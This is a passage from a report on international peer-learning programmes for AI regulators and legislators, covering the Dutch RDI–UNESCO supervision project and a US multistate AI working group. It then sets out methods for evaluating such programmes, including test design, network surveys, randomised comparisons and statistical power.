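The EU AI Act requires each member state to have competent authorities that supervise AI systems. Many of these authorities had to prepare before they knew exactly what their job would be. In June 2024 the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) told their government that it had to decide soon who would supervise what, because the first parts of the Act would apply from early 2025. They also asked for enough money and staff in time (RDI, *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*, 2024).

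By then the RDI was already working with UNESCO. Their project, Supervising AI by Competent Authorities, began in October 2023 with European Commission funding, as the RDI announced in *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023). UNESCO was to review how countries supervised AI, collect good practices, describe ways to organise supervision and help the Dutch authority in person. The European Commission (2023) also wanted the project to involve authorities from other EU countries, which faced the same difficulties.

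The project therefore combined expert advice to one authority with peer learning among several. Supervisors in two countries could compare, for example, how many inspectors they need or which authority should take a complaint about a hospital's ranking system. An expert roundtable in Paris in May 2025 included sessions on building capacity across authorities and on ways to put supervision into practice. The agenda, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), lists speakers from the RDI and the Commission.

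The European Commission, which funded the work, says UNESCO provided supervisors with analysis, training, practical tools and consultations. This does not show what supervisors did with that support. It would be more useful for a supervisor to report, for example, that an authority in another country had used one of UNESCO's tools in an inspection, or had copied a Dutch agreement on which agency takes which cases. It would be just as useful to know that an authority had tried a tool and given up on it.

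The project also had to reconcile two standards, both of which the Commission describes it as supporting. The AI Act is binding law, while UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is a set of global principles that UNESCO wants countries to follow. Supervisors can learn from both, but they need to know that, of the two, companies can be fined only for breaking the AI Act.

The project could show the Dutch supervisors what a similar authority abroad spent, though it could not give them the budget they had asked for. A peer's figures may be more useful here than an expert's, because a finance ministry can check them with the other country.

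### American state legislators

In the United States, individual states make many of the new rules on AI, and their legislators often have few staff to advise them on technical subjects. In May 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic senator in Connecticut, said he planned to bring some of these legislators together. The group began with more than 60 members and grew to more than 200 from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. It includes both Democrats and Republicans.

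The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank in Washington, convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group and did its administrative work. FPF called itself a neutral facilitator and said that the legislators chose the agenda and topics (Future of Privacy Forum, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*). In October 2024, it described the group as a way to prepare for the 2025 legislative sessions (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

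Legislators met to discuss AI and heard from outside speakers. One speaker, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, discussed bills from Connecticut and Texas with the group and urged members to prohibit discrimination by algorithms and let people sue companies that broke the law. Members also worked on texts together. In an open letter (IAPP, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*), they announced that they would publish draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025 and hold online sessions to collect comments. They added that a draft by some members did not have the support of all the others.

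The group continued after the forum stopped coordinating it in February 2025. In May its members were preparing a letter against a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that a technology policy centre at Princeton University took over convening the group and held a first forum on state AI policy that September. It also says Maroney leads a steering committee.

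The group's members thus kept working together after losing their first convenor, and the Africa-Asia network has yet to show it can do the same. It was easier for the group because its members live in one country and had a common threat to respond to, and because a letter takes almost no resources to produce.

### Tracing an idea from one bill to another

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, the same spring that a similar bill by Maroney failed in Connecticut. IAPP's copy of the open letter lists both Maroney and Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the Colorado law, as signatories. So the two men knew each other's work, and their bills probably have something in common.

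But this does not show that the group caused the similarity. The model bills promised for January 2025 cannot have influenced Colorado's law, which had passed eight months earlier. Conversations in the group's first year could have influenced it, but legislators had ways to copy one another long before the group existed. Maroney could have sent his draft directly to Rodriguez, or both could have borrowed from the EU's AI Act or from a company's proposal.

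Shared unusual wording is better evidence of copying than a shared topic. If one state's bill cited a section number that exists only in the other state's laws, somebody almost certainly copied the text. As with the Kenyan and Ghanaian guides, early drafts and emails might then show how it got from one state to the other.

Copied wording also doesn't show that legislators have gained capacity. The group would have a stronger case if a legislator had used lessons from colleagues to reject or improve a clause and could explain why.

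### Who influences the legislators

Critics of such groups worry that a convenor with wealthy supporters can steer officials who have no other source of advice. They can point to the Future of Privacy Forum's own report, *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, which lists the think tank's supporters as more than 220 member companies, over 55 academics, over 20 advocates and civil society groups, and five foundations. Companies outnumbered advocates and civil society groups by about eleven to one. The figures do not show how much each supporter paid, or whether any money was meant for the legislators' group.

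As with the German support for national AI strategies, a convenor can have influence without pressuring anyone, for example by choosing which bills to summarise. A legislator with one assistant may have no time to look for other bills. Foundations can have this influence too, even though they usually have no product to sell. They may have firm views on which risks matter, and legislators may examine a charity's motives less carefully than a company's.

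Campaigners made a related complaint about a working group on AI that a Maryland bill proposed in March 2025. Almost all its members were to be industry and business representatives. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America and EPIC asked the state senate to give seats to workers, civil rights groups and consumers, as the federation reports in *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection* (2025).

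Defenders of the multistate group can reply that its members were elected legislators, not companies, and set the agenda themselves. They planned to publish their drafts and ask for comments. The think tank's supporters were mixed, and the group listened to EPIC, whose proposals would have cost many companies money. Defenders can also argue that without a convenor, legislators would still have few staff, and lobbyists would still visit them one at a time, with no colleague from another state there to disagree.

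This last argument is the strongest, but a summary from an organisation that calls itself neutral is harder for a legislator to discount than advice from a company's lobbyist, whose aims everyone knows. Choosing the agenda also protects members less than it seems to if they know about only some of the options.

The letter against the federal proposal is weak evidence for either side. One member, the Virginia delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, told Privacy Daily that the proposal appeared to be part of an industry effort to stop state bills. A group controlled by industry would probably not have opposed it. But the members prepared the letter after the think tank had left, so it does not show how freely they discussed such matters while the think tank was involved.

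The open letter and the Maryland campaign contain the main proposed safeguards: public drafts, time for comments, a clear statement of who supports a text, and a balance of interests among participants. These safeguards work only if people with small budgets can use them. A consumer group with two employees, for example, may miss a comment period that a large company's lawyers have had on their calendars for weeks.

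Convenors could add a simple record of each draft, listing who paid for the meeting where members discussed it, who wrote the first version, and who suggested each important change. Legislators could still speak in confidence, since the record would not cover their conversations. It would also help with attribution, because an evaluator could look up how a clause got from Connecticut to Colorado.

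## Measuring the effects of a programme

Officials can learn a good deal from a year of meetings without any change in how their ministry handles AI incidents. An evaluator therefore has to measure each step from contact to institutional change, and then estimate how much would have changed without the programme. GSDRC, a British research service on governance and development, considers measurement and attribution the main difficulty in judging outside support for public-sector reform. It found that the literature consisted largely of success stories, along with failures that writers blamed on not having followed a particular approach. Readers will therefore rarely learn from this literature when an approach itself doesn't work.

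### Kirkpatrick's four levels

The best-known way to sort the effects of training comes from Don Kirkpatrick, who began publishing a series of four articles on it in November 1959. According to *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009), he wrote about reaction, learning, behaviour and results but did not call them levels. His son Jim's company now sells courses in the model. *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2022) gives the current definitions.

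| Level | What an evaluator asks | Nearest link in a peer network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Did participants like the training, take an active part and find it relevant to their jobs? | None |
| 2. Learning | Did they gain the intended knowledge, skills, attitudes, confidence and commitment? | Individual learning |
| 3. Behaviour | Do they apply what they learned at work? | Part of transfer |
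| 4. Results | Did the intended outcomes follow from the training and the support that came after it? | Institutional change |

The model fits a course better than a peer network. It has no level for contact or trust, since a trainer doesn't usually need participants to call one another afterwards. The behaviour level covers participants but not their colleagues, so an official who uses a new checklist would count as a success even if no colleague does. An evaluator of a peer network therefore has to add measures of contact, trust and colleagues' behaviour.

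Evaluators measure the early levels far more often than the later ones. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick cite a 2009 survey by an American trainers' association, which found that evaluators measured reaction at 78% of training events, behaviour at 25% and results at 15%. They advise organisers to plan in reverse, starting with the results they want. For example, a convenor could start with the goal that a ministry can decide within a day whether to switch off a hospital's ranking system, then work out what staff would have to do differently, what they would have to learn, and finally what kind of meeting would teach it.

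Good results at one level may not lead to good results at the next. Williamson, Barker and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, tested a one-year programme called SPIRIT in six health policy agencies in Sydney. It included staff training, sessions for leaders and meetings with researchers. In 98% of answers on the feedback forms, participants called the workshops interesting, and in 95% they said they would probably use the information. Staff also rated their own research skills about 1.6 points higher on a scale from 7 to 35. But there was no measurable change in how much staff interacted with researchers, or in whether the agencies had written processes that encouraged the use of research.

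### Testing what officials learned

The cheapest way to measure learning is to ask participants how much they know, but their answers are hard to interpret. In *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) combined studies from education and workplace training and found that self-ratings correlated more strongly with motivation and satisfaction than with learning. Nearly a third of the evaluations they examined had treated self-rated knowledge as evidence of learning. Self-ratings can also fall when people learn something, because they discover how much they had overlooked.

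A marked exercise is a better way to measure a programme's effects. Each official gets a short file on an invented incident, containing a hospital's complaint, a page of system logs and a letter from the company. The official has 90 minutes to write down what to request, whom to inform and who may order a shutdown. Two assessors, who do not know which officials took part in the programme or when each official wrote the answer, mark the answers against a list they agreed on beforehand.

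The exercise needs at least two versions of similar difficulty, with half the officials starting on each. Otherwise, higher scores on an easier second version would look like learning. One question should concern a system the group never discussed, such as one that allocates welfare payments, to test whether officials can apply a lesson or only repeat it.

### Finding changes in the home institution

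To measure transfer, an evaluator can collect the ministry's procedures before and after the programme, with the date of every draft. The dates show whether staff had started writing a procedure before the programme began. The evaluator should then check a sample of incident records to see whether staff, including those who never attended a meeting, follow the procedure.

Ørnemark suggests asking whether a new practice replaced an old habit, merged with it or filled a gap, and later checking whether staff have gone back to their old ways. She warns that organisers can underestimate staff resistance to procedures that fill a gap, and the lack of incentives to use them, although such procedures may look the easiest to introduce.

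Recording changes as they happen helps because people soon forget how a change began. Government Partnerships International gives its partners a one-page form for noting changes in attitudes or behaviour and why these might matter. The form has room for setbacks, such as emails that show resistance to a new procedure. By contrast, an evaluation of the Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative found plenty of anecdotes about what individuals had gained, but could not readily show any effect on their institutions. The initiative had left finance ministries to track how they used the lessons, and nobody had done so systematically.

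Serious incidents are too rare to show within two years whether a ministry has become better at handling them, so an evaluator can simulate one. The duty team receives a call about a faulty system and has two hours to respond. Observers note how long the team takes to reach someone with the authority to decide. Because a team can quickly make the wrong decision, they also note whether it asks for the right records and can justify what it decides.

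The first simulation also gives the team practice. Suppose participating ministries took 90 minutes to reach a decision-maker before the programme and 30 minutes afterwards, while comparison ministries went from 90 minutes to 60 because they had already done the drill once. The programme's estimated effect is then (90 − 30) − (90 − 60) = 30 minutes, half the estimate from a simple before-and-after comparison.

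### Mapping whom officials consult

An evaluator can measure contact, and to some extent trust, by giving each official a list of the participants and asking them to tick those they have consulted, without the convenor's help, about a work problem in the past three months. Two officials have an active tie if each ticks the other. Network density is the share of possible ties that are active.

A group of n officials has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 officials have 20 × 19/2 = 190. If 57 pairs have an active tie, the density is 57/190 = 0.30.

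Now suppose eight officials leave, and that ties were spread about evenly across the group. The remaining 12 officials form 66 possible pairs, of which about 20, or 30%, still have active ties. The group has lost almost two-thirds of its active ties, but its density is still 0.30. An evaluator should therefore report the number of ties as well as the density.

The loss is greater if the best-connected members leave. Suppose each of the eight leavers had eight ties, and 15 of these ties were between two of them. Their departure would remove 49 ties and leave eight among the other 12 officials, a density of 0.12.

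The survey has to start before the first meeting, because some officials will already know one another. In the twelve-month example, ten of the 190 pairs are colleagues from the same ministry. If all ten are among the 57 active ties, only 47 of the 180 pairs from different countries are active, or 26%. If only 15 of the 20 officials answer the survey, both sides can confirm a tie in only 105 pairs, and the evaluator should treat the other 85 as unknown rather than inactive.

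A denser network is not always better. Officials may consult fewer colleagues once they have learned what they needed, and Burt's work on gaps between groups suggests that contacts outside the network are also valuable. The survey should include a few blank lines where officials can name outside contacts, and a question about what they did differently after their last consultation.

### Why national indices are too coarse

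Several organisations score whole countries on how ready they are to use or govern AI. Using one of these indices would save a convenor from collecting data, but a programme for two officials per ministry could succeed completely without changing any indicator. A health ministry's new night procedure, for example, would probably not count at all. If an index gives equal weight to 22 indicators, even a country that goes from zero to full marks on one of them gains only 4.5 points out of 100.

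The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It warns against treating the results as a judgment or ranking of any country's governance capacity. Such an assessment can still help a convenor choose a topic. For example, fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which suggests that many officials would have reason to discuss them.

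Scores may also reflect effort more than results. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a model of national cybersecurity capacity that assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors mostly rely on workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups. A country can score well on public awareness because it ran a campaign, even if nobody knows how many people the campaign reached or whether they understood it. Using the same method to evaluate a peer network would add another problem, because the network trains the kind of officials assessors consult. A country's score could rise because its officials describe their work better, or fall because they have become more candid.

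Different indices also give different results. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices that found an average correlation of only 33 to 47%. A convenor who can choose among them will probably find one that shows improvement. Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD itself notes that countries are hard to compare, because comparable data are limited and AI and AI policy change rapidly.

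The number of courses or people trained measures only how much the convenor delivered, and it was a poor guide to results in BCURE. A convenor can double it by repeating an ineffective course.

### Comparing participants with similar officials

Even good measures cannot show what a programme caused if evaluators apply them only to participants. In the Sydney trial, the average score for checking the quality and relevance of research rose from 1.74 before the programme to 2.55 after it, on a scale up to 3. After allowing for the general trend over the period, Williamson and colleagues estimated the programme's effect at 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.57. Attributing the whole rise to the programme would have put its effect at 0.81, more than ten times as large.

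Selecting participants by lottery gives the clearest comparison. The convenor screens the applicants and then draws participants at random from those who qualify, so the programme doesn't have to admit unsuitable officials. This requires more qualified applicants than places, and the convenor has to accept that some excellent candidates will miss out. The evaluator also has to keep measuring the qualified applicants who weren't selected, who have little reason to cooperate unless they get something in return.

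Phased entry may be easier to defend politically because everybody eventually takes part and chance decides only the order. In Sydney, two agencies began in each of three successive six-month periods, and the researchers measured all six agencies every six months. They compared agencies that had started with those that had not, and each agency with its own earlier results. This let them learn something from only six organisations, although the survey's response rate was 56% overall and fell to 38% in one round.

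Under phased entry, the comparison ends when the last group joins, so slow results are hard to measure. According to the trial's protocol, *Supporting Policy In health with Research*, the primary aim was to test whether agencies used more research in specific policy products. The researchers later realised that such a product can take over a year to complete, so this measure could not reliably show change in the time they had. Phased entry can work for measuring changes in skills and incident procedures, but a national AI strategy that takes three or four years would need a longer comparison.

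If the convenor insists on choosing the best candidates, the evaluator can compare those who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed. Suppose a panel scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Officials who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so a jump in later results at the cut-off is likely to come from the programme. The method requires written scores, a cut-off that nobody overrides, even at a minister's request, and many applicants close to it. For the same precision, it usually needs well over twice as many applicants as a lottery does. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence of how the programme affects the strongest candidates.

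Spillovers disturb all these comparisons, because an official who learns something useful may tell people in the comparison group.

| Design | What it needs | How spillovers disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | More qualified applicants than places, and follow-up of the losers | Participants teach the losers, which makes the programme look less effective |
| Phased entry | A random order, repeated measurement, and results that appear before the last group joins | Early entrants teach those still waiting. Ministries may also postpone reforms until their turn, which makes the programme look more effective |
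| Near-miss applicants | Written scores, a strict cut-off and many applicants near it | Officials on either side of the cut-off may work in the same office |
| Case methods | Dated documents, and access to people outside the programme | A lesson that has passed through several offices is harder to trace |

Suppose a network raises the share of participating ministries with a working incident procedure from 20% to 50%. Its members also help comparison ministries, whose share rises to 35%. A trial would show a difference of 15 percentage points between the groups, half the network's 30-point effect on participants, because the comparison ministries benefited too.

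An evaluator can reduce spillovers from participants to the comparison group by randomly assigning whole ministries instead of individual officials, so that close colleagues are in the same group. It also helps to ask comparison ministries where each new procedure came from. A second comparison group, from a region with no participants, would be less exposed to spillovers but might differ from the participants in other ways.

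### Tracing causes in a few cases

When only five or ten governments take part and none can serve as a fair comparison, evaluators can examine each case in detail, as the realist evaluation of BCURE did.

In contribution analysis, the evaluator sets out the steps by which the programme is expected to have its effects, then collects evidence for each step and for other explanations. If a ministry adopted a procedure after its official heard about one abroad, the evaluator would also ask whether a scandal, a new minister or a consultant could have led to it. The steps must be specific enough for evidence to show that they are wrong. A claim such as "officials exchange views and capacity improves" is too vague to test because it is consistent with almost any course of events.

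In outcome harvesting, evaluators collect changes that have already happened and then investigate whether the programme contributed to them. This suits networks because members may use a lesson in ways that nobody planned, and it can also find spillovers. The main risk is that members report only successes, as in PEMPAL's success stories, so evaluators should also ask about reforms that failed.

Process tracing is a way of weighing evidence about how a particular change came about. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a ministry's procedure is as likely to have come from the network as from somewhere else. The evaluator looks for an email, sent before the first draft, in which the participant passes on a foreign colleague's form. If the procedure came from the network, there is perhaps a 40% chance of finding such an email, since people also talk on the phone. Otherwise the chance is 2%.

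If the email turns up, the probability that the network was the source rises to

(0.5 × 0.40)/(0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95.

If it does not, the probability falls only to about 0.38. Evidence about whether the participant attended the relevant session has the opposite pattern. If the network was the source, the participant was almost certainly there, so absence would greatly lower the probability. But most participants attend most sessions, so attendance raises it only a little.

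These numbers are rough judgements, and evaluators should write them down before searching, while they don't yet know which answer would please the convenor. Even a perfect trace showing that the procedure came from a foreign colleague can't rule out that the ministry would have found a similar one in a published guide a month later.

### How large an effect a trial can detect

Suppose a lottery puts 60 officials in a programme and 60 in a comparison group, and all of them later take the marked exercise. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power). They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the programme does nothing. The smallest effect that meets both conditions, in standard deviations, is

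(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n),

where n is the number of officials in each group. With n = 60, the result is about 0.51. That is about as large as the smallest examination gains from the econometrics training in Pakistan.

This formula assumes that each official's score is independent of the others. In practice, colleagues share a director, a budget and a set of habits. If the lottery assigns whole ministries, the evaluator has to multiply the result by

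√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of officials per ministry and ρ is the intra-ministry correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between ministries. If each group consists of 12 ministries with five officials each, and ρ is 0.3, the multiplier is √2.2, or about 1.48. The smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.76 standard deviations. In statistical terms, the 60 officials in each group are worth only about 27 independent ones.

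Even 0.76 is an underestimate, because 1.96 and 0.84 are accurate only for a large number of ministries. The usual correction for having 24 raises the result to about 0.79. The evaluator also has to guess ρ in advance. If it turns out to be 0.5, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.89 before that correction.

A lottery among so few ministries can also produce lopsided groups. If six of the 24 already have a good incident procedure, there is a 15% chance that at least five of them end up in the same group. The convenor can avoid this by pairing similar ministries and drawing one from each pair.

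Inviting more officials from the same ministries does little to make smaller effects detectable. With 12 ministries per group and the same correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable effect stays above about 0.63 however many officials each ministry sends. Spreading the 60 places over 30 ministries, with two officials each, would reduce it to about 0.58. But a ministry may need several trained people before it changes a routine, so the arrangement that makes effects easier to detect may not be the best one for the programme.

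Testing everyone beforehand is often a cheaper improvement. If scores before and after the programme correlate at 0.7, both within and between ministries, adjusting for the earlier scores reduces 0.76 to about 0.54. In Sydney, Williamson and colleagues measured repeatedly, which let them plan for an effect of only 0.25 standard deviations with six agencies. Their estimate was still imprecise, as the gain in confidence could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.1 points, or from almost nothing to half a standard deviation.

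Many useful programmes may have small effects. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations without scores from before the programme, a trial would need about 390 officials per group if their results were independent, or roughly 170 ministries per group with five officials from each. The total of almost 350 ministries is far more than any AI network could recruit. A small trial that finds no significant effect therefore does not show that the programme failed.

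Several networks could get a more precise answer by using the same exercise and combining their results. Evaluators of programmes that promote the use of research have missed this opportunity. Nduku and colleagues based most of their findings on only one or two studies each because the studies measured results so differently. They recommend standard measures.

### A two-year evaluation plan

The hypothetical programme for ten health ministries is too small for a conclusive trial. With 20 officials in each group, two per ministry, the trial would detect only effects of about 1.0 standard deviation or larger. Selecting ministries by lottery is still worthwhile because it prevents the convenor from choosing those most likely to improve, and the evaluator can combine it with process tracing.

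The convenor recruits 20 qualified ministries, pairs them by size and existing procedures, and draws one ministry from each pair to take part. The other ten wait. Both groups receive the same written guidance at the start, so the comparison shows what a year of meetings adds to that guidance. The waiting ministries get a place after month 24 if the programme continues, or advice of similar value if it does not.

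Boral-Rolland and Ørnemark recommend setting up monitoring before the exchange begins and agreeing on what partners expect, would like and would love to see. Here the convenor might expect regular contact between members, like to see staff using a new procedure, and love to see ministries handle incidents better. An evaluator who does not work for the convenor then follows this schedule.

| Month | Work |
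|---|---|
| 1–2 | Publish the plan and the stopping rules. Give all 40 officials the marked exercise and the contact survey, run a simulated incident in each ministry, and collect existing procedures. Hold the lottery afterwards |
| 3–14 | The programme runs. Record costs, attendance and reported changes every month |
| 8 | Repeat the contact survey |
| 14 | Repeat the marked exercise |
| 18 | Find everyone who has changed jobs, and collect new drafts of procedures |
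| 24 | Repeat the exercise, the survey and the simulated incident. Trace the origin of each new procedure |

The evaluator should withhold the baseline results from both groups until the end, because giving participants their results can be part of a programme. SPIRIT, for example, began by presenting each agency's leaders with their own results and helping them set goals.

If one in five participants changes jobs each year, about seven of the 20 will have left their posts by month 24. The evaluator should collect private contact details at the start, with permission, and keep leavers in the group the lottery assigned them to. Dropping them would distort the comparison if, for example, the most capable participants found better jobs. In a short interview, the evaluator can find out whether a leaver still uses the lessons in another public post and whether anyone at the old ministry does.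 Departures from the two groups are also worth comparing, since ministries could lose staff if the programme makes officials more employable.

The evaluation should count the time people spend as well as the money. At 118 hours each, the 20 participants would spend 2,360 hours on the programme, or well over a year of full-time work. The convenor should also log the hours it spends choosing and matching ministries, because Ørnemark reports that this preparation often goes unrecorded. The evaluation would take about 520 hours of officials' time. The 40 officials would spend five hours each on exercises and surveys, and four duty staff per ministry would take part in two simulations of two hours each.

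Suppose the programme costs $300,000, and that at month 24 five participating ministries and two waiting ones each have a new procedure that works in the simulation. Subtracting the two developed without the meetings leaves three additional procedures, at a cost of $100,000 each. This is a better estimate than the $60,000 obtained by dividing the cost by all five, but it is very uncertain, since a difference of three among so few ministries could easily arise by chance.

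The convenor and the funder should agree before the lottery on which results would justify stopping:

- By month 8, fewer than five of the 20 participants have consulted a member from another country without the convenor's help. The convenor then cancels the return visits and ends the programme early.
- At month 24, participating ministries with a new, working procedure outnumber the waiting ministries that have one by fewer than two. The convenor then stops the meetings and keeps sending out the written guidance.
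- Several members adopt the same procedure and it fails in the simulation, or a leak harms someone who spoke candidly. The convenor suspends the programme until it has dealt with the cause.

The month-24 rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If the programme raised the share of ministries with a working procedure from 20% to 50%, the rule would stop it about 23% of the time. If the programme had no effect and the share was 20% in both groups, it would continue about 20% of the time. Before acting on a narrow result, the funder should look at what the evaluator learned by tracing each procedure. For example, a gap of one ministry might justify another year if dated emails show that four ministries took their procedures from fellow members. A gap of three would mean much less if all three ministries had drafts before the first meeting.
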